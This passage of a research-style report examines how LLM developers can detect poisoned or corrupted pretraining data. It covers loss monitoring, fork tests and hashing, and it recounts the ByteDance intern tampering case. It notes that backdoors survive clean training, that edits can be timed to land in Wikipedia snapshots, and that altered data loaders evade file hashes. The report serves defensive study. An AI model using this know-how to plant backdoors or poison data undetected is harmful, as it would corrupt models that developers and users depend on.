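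An alarm would come within about ten days only if the forecast were also too low by its full error, which would put the readings 2.5σ above the forecast. Even then, the developer could reasonably blame the forecast. Detection is somewhat more likely in the early weeks, because evenly mixed bad data raises the loss most at the start. But Marin's reported errors are for final losses, so the developer would need a separate record of how accurate its forecasts are early in a run.

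By the scaling laws used earlier, an unexplained 0.003 nats in a run of this size is equivalent to losing between 6% and 15% of the training text. A less accurate forecast would hide much more degradation. Backdoors and false facts would go undetected for all 90 days at any evaluation interval because they hardly change the held-out loss.

### What could expose it after the run

Final benchmarks can reveal a fault that didn't show in the loss curves, if the fault mostly affects one skill. The Marin team noticed the GSM8K problem because the model scored far below every comparison model. The average over all 19 benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, since the model averaged 63.0 points and OLMo 2 32B, an open model of the same size, averaged 63.2. After retraining with cleaner data and better shuffling, the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the HumanEval programming score rose from 29.3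 to 42.7. The original programming score had also been far too low, but it stood out less because some comparison models scored even lower.

Benchmarks are much less useful for detecting a small, general loss of quality. Over one stretch of Bloomberg's final run, validation loss improved by about 0.016 nats, five times the harm in the 90-day example. Yet accuracy rose by one point on MMLU and fell by half a point on a subset of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Nobody could infer a 0.003-nat change from such inconsistent scores.

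A more direct method is a matched rerun, in which the developer trains the model again without the suspect data and keeps everything else the same. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes what this requires. If the random seed, the list of shards and the share given to each source are the same, every processor receives the same text at every step. An exact repeat also needs the same versions of the software and the tokeniser. Downloading a web source again breaks the match because its pages have changed.

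Software changes can also break the match. Argonne's engineers maintain their own version of a public training program and merged outside updates into it 46 times in seven weeks. Any update could change the random numbers, and therefore the run. After each merge, they train for 50 steps and check that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use are exactly the same as before. A developer without such records would find it hard to reproduce a run that began three months earlier.

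Even when two runs are perfectly matched, their losses will differ partly by chance, because the models begin to diverge as soon as one reads a batch that the other doesn't. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.003 nats, as in the small models of Subramanyam and colleagues, the smallest difference that a single pair of runs can reliably detect is about 0.012 nats, four times the harm in the 90-day example. Larger models may be less noisy, but measuring that would require repeated full runs. Many small proxy runs could detect a smaller difference, but their result may not hold at full size.

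A rival model's better score is even weaker evidence of degradation. Nemotron Nano 12B, an NVIDIA model with less than half as many parameters as Marin's, scored 68.3 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while Marin's retrained model scored 15.3. The Marin team doesn't treat this gap as a sign of a fault, since the NVIDIA model's training mixture probably explains its strength in mathematics and code. Rival models differ in data, architecture and training methods, so a developer whose model is slightly disappointing has many other explanations to consider before suspecting poisoned data.

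### What late discovery costs

When bad data enters partway through a run, the developer loses all the training between the last clean checkpoint and the decision to stop. The table shows this loss for the 90-day example, assuming a checkpoint from day 30 exists. The second row uses correlated readings, which delay the alarm to about day 55.

| When the bad data entered | When the staff stopped or finished the run | Training lost | Share of the run | Approximate H100 hours |
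|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 43, after an alarm | 13 days | 14% | 110,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 58, after a slower alarm | 28 days | 31% | 230,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 90, after the final tests | 60 days | 67% | 500,000 |
| Day 1 | Day 90, after the final tests | 90 days | 100% | 750,000 |

The compute figures are for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They are based on the computing efficiency of Li and colleagues' smallest proxy run, and a large cluster may be more or less efficient.

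A proxy test seems to use little compute compared with these losses. The earlier example test, which could detect 0.5% random tokens, used 348 small runs and about 9,000 H100 hours, roughly one day of the large run. If it could prevent a loss of 13 days, it would on average save more compute than it uses whenever the chance of catching such a shard is above about 8%.

Infrequent or short-lived checkpoints can increase the amount of training lost in a rollback. The Marin team kept a permanent checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and replaced more frequent temporary ones as training went on. Because the size of a step changed during training, permanent checkpoints were between 84 billion and 336 billion tokens apart, or 0.7% to 2.6% of the run, so the spacing alone would add only a small loss. A developer who keeps only the latest few checkpoints risks losing much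 more, because if detection takes weeks, they may all date from after the bad data entered training. Developers should therefore keep checkpoints for at least as long as the slowest check they hope to act on takes to detect a problem.

The Marin team discarded the faulty last stage of its 32-billion-parameter run, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens. That equals about 17% of the 6.44 trillion tokens that went into the final model. Without the checkpoint at step 160,000, the team would have had to repeat the whole run to correct the shuffle.

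A developer doesn't always have to restart training when the harm is general and evenly spread. If bad data has only replaced good text, the developer can make up for it by training longer on clean text. In the 90-day example, that would take another 6% to 15% of the original token count, or about 6 to 14 days instead of 90. The developer would have to raise the learning rate again after the planned schedule ends. The Marin team did this with its 8-billion-parameter model when it unexpectedly got more computing time. It had expected a large loss spike, but the loss rose briefly and then fell to slightly below its earlier level.

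Further training is a poor remedy if the bad data taught the model something false or planted a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, part of the backdoor's effect survived further training on clean data. A developer who has measured only a small rise in loss can't tell whether the data did either, and so can't be sure that a few extra days of training will repair the model.

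## Can poisoning be told apart from ordinary data problems?

Held-out loss can show only whether a model is worse than it should be. Controlled experiments can often trace the harm to a particular source of text, but they cannot show whether anyone intended it. Evidence of intent has to come from records outside the training run, such as file histories and access logs.

### Ordinary faults that resemble poisoning

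Most faults that disturb a loss curve have innocent causes. The table lists six of these causes, each with a check that distinguishes it from a newly arrived batch of harmful text.

| Ordinary cause | How it looks | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated text | Training loss drops when the copies arrive, but held-out loss barely improves | A search for repeated paragraphs finds the copies |
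| Changed filter or crawl | Held-out loss shifts in some domains from the date of the change | Running the old filter on the same pages restores the old loss |
| Tokeniser or formatting error | Loss jumps on all text of one format, whatever its source | Converting the tokens back to text doesn't reproduce the original |
| Poor shuffling | Training loss moves to a new level while held-out loss stays smooth | The shift disappears when the same files arrive in a new order |
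| Learning-rate instability | Spikes, or a slow rise in loss | The size of the parameter updates jumps before the loss does, and the fault returns on different text |
| Silent hardware error | A spike, lasting damage or no visible sign | The same step gives a different result on another machine |

The drop in loss caused by duplicates is easiest to see in fine-tuning, where a model reads a small dataset several times. Marin calls it an "epoch cliff" because the loss falls abruptly each time the model starts another pass through the data. In pretraining, one repeated shard among thousands should cause a much smaller drop.

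Changing the data mixture can look like poisoning even when it improves the model. After 3.78 trillion tokens, the Marin team moved its 8-billion-parameter model to a mixture built around higher-quality web text, and the loss on Paloma's sample of C4 rose sharply. The resulting model still scored 65.3 on MMLU, ahead of OLMo 2 7B at 63.9. The team suspects that the new text was formatted less like C4, but nobody investigated this. In a later stage with different web text, the C4 loss fell a lot.

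In the same project, training loss also rose slowly, as a developer might expect from a steady supply of bad text. The rise began when the team took the model that had scored 65.3 on MMLU and lowered the learning rate much further. Resetting the optimiser and removing weight decay did not help, and the rise returned in another run with a slightly different mixture. The team then reran the training while recording the size of each part of the model, and found that the output layer was growing out of control. Adding a small penalty on large logits fixed the problem.

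The order of events can help identify the cause of a sudden spike. Marin reports that in its 32-billion-parameter run, jumps in the size of the updates always came before jumps in the gradients, and loss spikes typically followed large gradients. Bad text normally produces the reverse order, with the loss rising first, because the software computes the loss on a batch before the model learns from it.

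Changing the data order is another quick way to check whether a bad batch caused a loss spike. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, a short post, describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu that never recovered from a spike. A bad batch was one possible cause, but a rerun with a new random seed spiked in about the same region. If the new seed also changed the data order, a spike caused by a bad batch should have moved. Runs that kept even a little of the usual position encoding were much more stable, which suggests that the architecture was at fault.

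None of these checks rules out sabotage. An insider could deliberately duplicate a shard or loosen a filter, and the loss curves would look the same as if it had happened by accident.

### The fork test, step by step

The fork test can show that a source of text caused the harm. For example, a developer could run it if the held-out loss flattened while the model was training on 100 billion tokens from a new supplier, between 700 and 800 billion tokens into a run of 1.4 trillion.

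1. Find the last checkpoint saved before the supplier's text entered the run. It must contain the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, as well as the model's parameters.
2. Rebuild the software from a trusted copy and repeat the first few dozen steps on the original data. The losses should match the original log. If they don't, something besides the text has changed, and the developer has to find it before going on.
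3. Continue one copy on the original data. If the match in the previous step was exact, the original run can serve as this control and saves the compute.
4. Continue a second copy with the supplier's documents replaced by trusted text of the same kind and length. Simply deleting the documents would shift every later batch, so the copies would differ in more than one way.
5. Continue a third copy with a different selection of trusted text in the same places. The gap between the second and third copies shows how much the loss moves when the text changes for no important reason.
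6. Score all the copies on the clean held-out set at the same steps, and compare the gaps with a threshold chosen beforehand.

If the supplier's text was useless, the Chinchilla estimate puts the control's loss about 0.0073 nats above the second copy's at 800 billion tokens. That difference would be fairly convincing if the two trusted copies differed by only 0.002 nats. If all three copies end at the same loss, the supplier's text is probably not the cause, and the problem may be in the code or in data the model trained on before the checkpoint.

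Each copy has to train on 100 billion tokens, about 7% of the run, which takes roughly 54,000 H100 hours by the earlier estimate for a model of this size. A developer can shorten the test by giving the suspect text a larger share of each batch, but this tests a higher concentration than the real run had.

Forks of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run showed that the data alone could not have caused its spikes. When the spikes became uncontrollable at step 80,000, the team restarted from that checkpoint several times, keeping the same pretraining data. Rebuilding the optimiser's stored history steadied the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes came back. Switching to a different optimiser, Muon, also failed. Adding normalisation inside the attention mechanism removed the spikes entirely, though the loss rose temporarily and took about 10 billion tokens to recover.

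The team's later restart at step 160,000 and the repairs to BLOOM were less informative because each changed several things at once. Teams under pressure to rescue a run have good reason to apply several remedies together, but then they can't tell which one worked.

A fork test is weakest when the suspect text has been in the mixture since the first step, because no clean checkpoint exists and both copies start with any damage already done. Removing the source still shows whether it is doing harm now, but not how much it did earlier.

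### Leaving out one source at a time

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular source can train one proxy model on the full mixture and one more for each source, with that source left out and the others scaled up in proportion. With twenty sources and three seeds per mixture, this takes 63 runs, including the controls. Repeatedly halving the pool takes fewer runs when only one source is bad, but leaving out one source at a time tests each source alongside all the others, as in the real run.

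The method finds only large faults. With three runs per arm at 10 billion tokens, it could detect random tokens only if they made up about 4% of the whole mixture. A source with a 5% share would therefore have to be about four-fifths random tokens for leaving it out to make a reliable difference.

Testing many sources also produces false alarms. If each harmless source has a 2.5% chance of looking harmful, the chance that at least one of twenty does is about 40%. Repeating the test on a flagged source with new random seeds removes most of these false alarms.

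Leaving out one source at a time can miss a fault that several sources share. Suppose two suppliers both copied a website that contained 250 documents planting a backdoor. About 250 documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so removing either supplier's data would not remove the backdoor, and both suppliers would seem harmless. The developer can catch this by also adding each source alone to a trusted mixture and testing the result.

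The value of a data source can also depend on what other sources it is mixed with. Marin found this in short trial runs that kept 70% ordinary pretraining text and varied the other 30%. Filling that 30% with "high-quality" text such as academic papers lowered the loss on similar held-out text but didn't improve benchmark scores. Filling it with FLAN, a collection of question-and-answer tasks, was worse than using only ordinary text. The best results came from 15% of each, so a developer who tested each source separately might have rejected both.

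### Replaying a step on other hardware

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong number without any error message, so the number can pass through the gradients into the model's parameters. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, simulated such faults in models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The effects included invalid values, short spikes in the loss and gradients, and permanent drift in the parameters. Bad text could also cause all of these except perhaps the invalid values.

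Recomputing the suspicious step, which Altenbernd and Wiesner tested as a remedy, also works as a diagnosis. The developer loads the state from just before the fault and runs the same batch on different machines. Suppose the original log shows a gradient size of 4.0, where about 0.2 is normal. If the other machines also get 4.0, the cause is the text or the state of the model. If they get 0.2, the original machine probably made an error. Healthy machines can differ slightly in rounding, so the developer needs to know how large those differences usually are.

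Repeating the step on the original machine is less reliable. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of training on faulty production hardware, found that recording intermediate values slowed the accelerators, which changed how often the errors occurred. A fault may therefore disappear when engineers investigate it, and they could wrongly blame the data.

Some errors never show in the training loss. *TrainSDC* (2026) separates faults that fade from those that do lasting damage by measuring the largest change in loss and the change that remains at the end of training. If a faulty machine did lasting damage on day 40 without a visible spike, a developer who later noticed the higher loss might blame the text added that week.

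Recording errors by machine as well as by shard helps separate hardware faults from bad data. A faulty chip spoils the results for any text it processes, so its errors should come from one machine and many shards. A bad shard spread through the run should cause errors on many machines.

### Reading the text

Someone eventually has to look at the documents. Random sampling works when a fault is common. If 5% of a shard is defective, a random sample of 100 documents has a 99% chance of including at least one defective document. If only 0.1% is defective, the chance is about 10%.

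Sorting documents by their loss under a trusted model makes reading them more productive, because the reader can start at both ends of the list. The highest losses usually come from random characters, damaged encodings, or text in a language the model hardly knows, and the lowest from repeated boilerplate, templates, and documents the model has already seen. Scores are more informative when compared with the normal range for the same kind of text, because ordinary code has a lower loss than ordinary prose.

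The reader should also sample the middle of the list, because fluent poison such as Poison Fountain's prose may not be at either end. Many honest web pages contain false claims and broken code, so mixing in unlabeled documents from a trusted source helps keep the reader from mistaking ordinary errors for sabotage.

People who read the data may still be unable to tell whether it was poisoned. Two thousand pages with the same wrong drug dose might come from an attacker, or from one mistaken page that many websites copied.

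### Evidence that someone meant it

To investigate intent, the developer has to find out who changed the data, when, and whether they had a legitimate reason. The developer can locate a change by recording a cryptographic hash when a shard arrives and again after every processing stage. If the hash matches on delivery but not when training begins, someone or some program inside the company altered the file in between.

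Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, proposed hashes as a defence against attackers who buy expired web addresses listed in a dataset. The publisher attaches the hash of the original content to each address, and the downloading program discards anything that doesn't match. After the team contacted the publishers, they added hashes to six of the ten datasets studied. The defence works only if the publisher is honest and the content was clean when first hashed.

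A mismatch between a file and its original version is weak evidence of an attack if such files often change for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared an image dataset collected in 2018 with the images at the same web addresses in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, 1.8 million no longer matched, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. If 62% of harmless files fail the check, a failure raises the odds of tampering by a factor of at most 1.6. But even one mismatch in a stored shard that nobody should have changed deserves an investigation.

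Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of this kind by searching for domains that had both changed owner and changed their images since the dataset appeared. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, one domain met both criteria, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. Using exact hashes, the team found two more, and in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse. In a collection of about 400 million images, the team found about 180 million that had changed and examined a few thousand of the domains, none of which seemed malicious.

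Dated snapshots can provide stronger evidence of poisoning. Wikipedia copies its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied. About a third of reversions come more than an hour after the edit. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it soon after.

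That timing is also detectable. If someone edited at random times, about 0.3% of their edits would fall in the hour before the article they edited was copied. Suppose volunteers reverted 20 edits from one account, and five of those edits had been made in that hour. The probability of this happening by chance is about two in a billion, so coincidence would be an unlikely explanation even among a million accounts. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators would prevent most such attacks. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

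The wider web is harder to check because most pages have no trusted original, and an honest owner may rewrite a page completely between two crawls. The developer may be able to date a change to within a month or so, but not identify who made it.

Inside a company, access logs can link a change to an account, but they may not show what the person wanted. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a Beijing engineer who received a prison sentence for deleting 89 terabytes of models and training data. The deletion was deliberate, but the engineer reportedly wanted to free server space for personal use, and the harm to the company's models was a side effect.

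### Why the base rate matters

Even good evidence may leave sabotage unlikely if sabotage is very rare to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | deliberate) / P(evidence | accident)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 shards that fork tests have shown to be harmful, 10 were deliberately poisoned. If the test detects deliberate and accidental damage equally well, a harmful result is not evidence of malice, so the probability that any one of these shards was poisoned is 1%.

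Suppose the developer then finds that a shard's hash has changed since delivery, and that this happens in half of the deliberate cases and 5% of the accidents, for instance when an engineer reprocesses a file and forgets to record it. That leaves 5 of the 10 deliberate cases and 49.5 of the 990 accidents, so the probability that the change was deliberate rises to 9%. The developer next finds in the access log that the change came from an account with no work to do on that data. Suppose that, among shards with a changed hash, 60% of the deliberate cases and 2% of the accidents have such a log entry. That leaves 3 deliberate cases and 0.99 accidents, which raises the probability to 75%.

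| Deliberate share of harmful shards | After the fork test | After the changed hash | After the log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 97% |

The same evidence might justify calling the police in one company and only a quiet conversation in another, depending on what share of data problems are poisoning. Nobody knows the true share. The search by Carlini and colleagues suggests that it is low for changed web content, but that search covered images and predates Poison Fountain. It also provides little evidence about insiders.

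An unchanged hash does not rule out sabotage either. In the invented example, half of the saboteurs leave the hash intact, perhaps because they altered the text before the company recorded the hash. An intact hash therefore lowers the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 0.5%.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company concerns an intern at ByteDance. The company says he tampered with code, but it has not alleged that he poisoned training data.

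TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that ByteDance said an intern had maliciously interfered with its model training. The company called online claims about 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated. It dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance says the tampering took place in June and July 2024 and that he did it because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

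*Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned web page that accuses the same intern, gives a longer period, five months. It alleges that he changed the random seeds, the direction of the optimiser and the loading of data in his colleagues' copy of PyTorch, inside software containers that the team's version control did not track. The page also accuses him of stopping large jobs and altering finished models, and says this delayed work on image and video generation.

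The intern's colleagues at first seem to have treated the failures as technical faults. The page describes meetings to debug the cluster and alleges that the intern attended them and adapted his code to the ideas he heard. It also says the irreproducible results made colleagues doubt their own findings. An accuser wrote this account, and ByteDance's public statements are much less detailed.

After an internal investigation, ByteDance concluded that the intern was responsible. The unsigned page mentions "clear evidence" but doesn't describe what first exposed him. EyeShenzhen (2024), citing a company insider, reports that he denied the accusation many times, blamed another intern and went to the police about defamation. According to Yicai's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, a Beijing court accepted the company's suit on 25 November 2024, so the reports from that month describe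 claims that no court had yet ruled on.

Much of the alleged method would work against training data. Changing the program that loads the text alters what the model reads without touching the stored files, so the files' hashes would still match. A developer can detect this by hashing each batch as it enters the model and comparing the result with a hash computed from the stored files on a separate machine. The developer also needs to hash the software containers.

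The case also affects how a developer should run a fork test. If both copies use the same altered software, both will be damaged and the data will seem harmless whether or not it is, so the developer rebuilds the software from a trusted copy before starting. If the account of the debugging meetings is accurate, it would also be wise to have someone outside the team choose the checkpoint and the replacement text, and to tell the team what was chosen only after the results are in.
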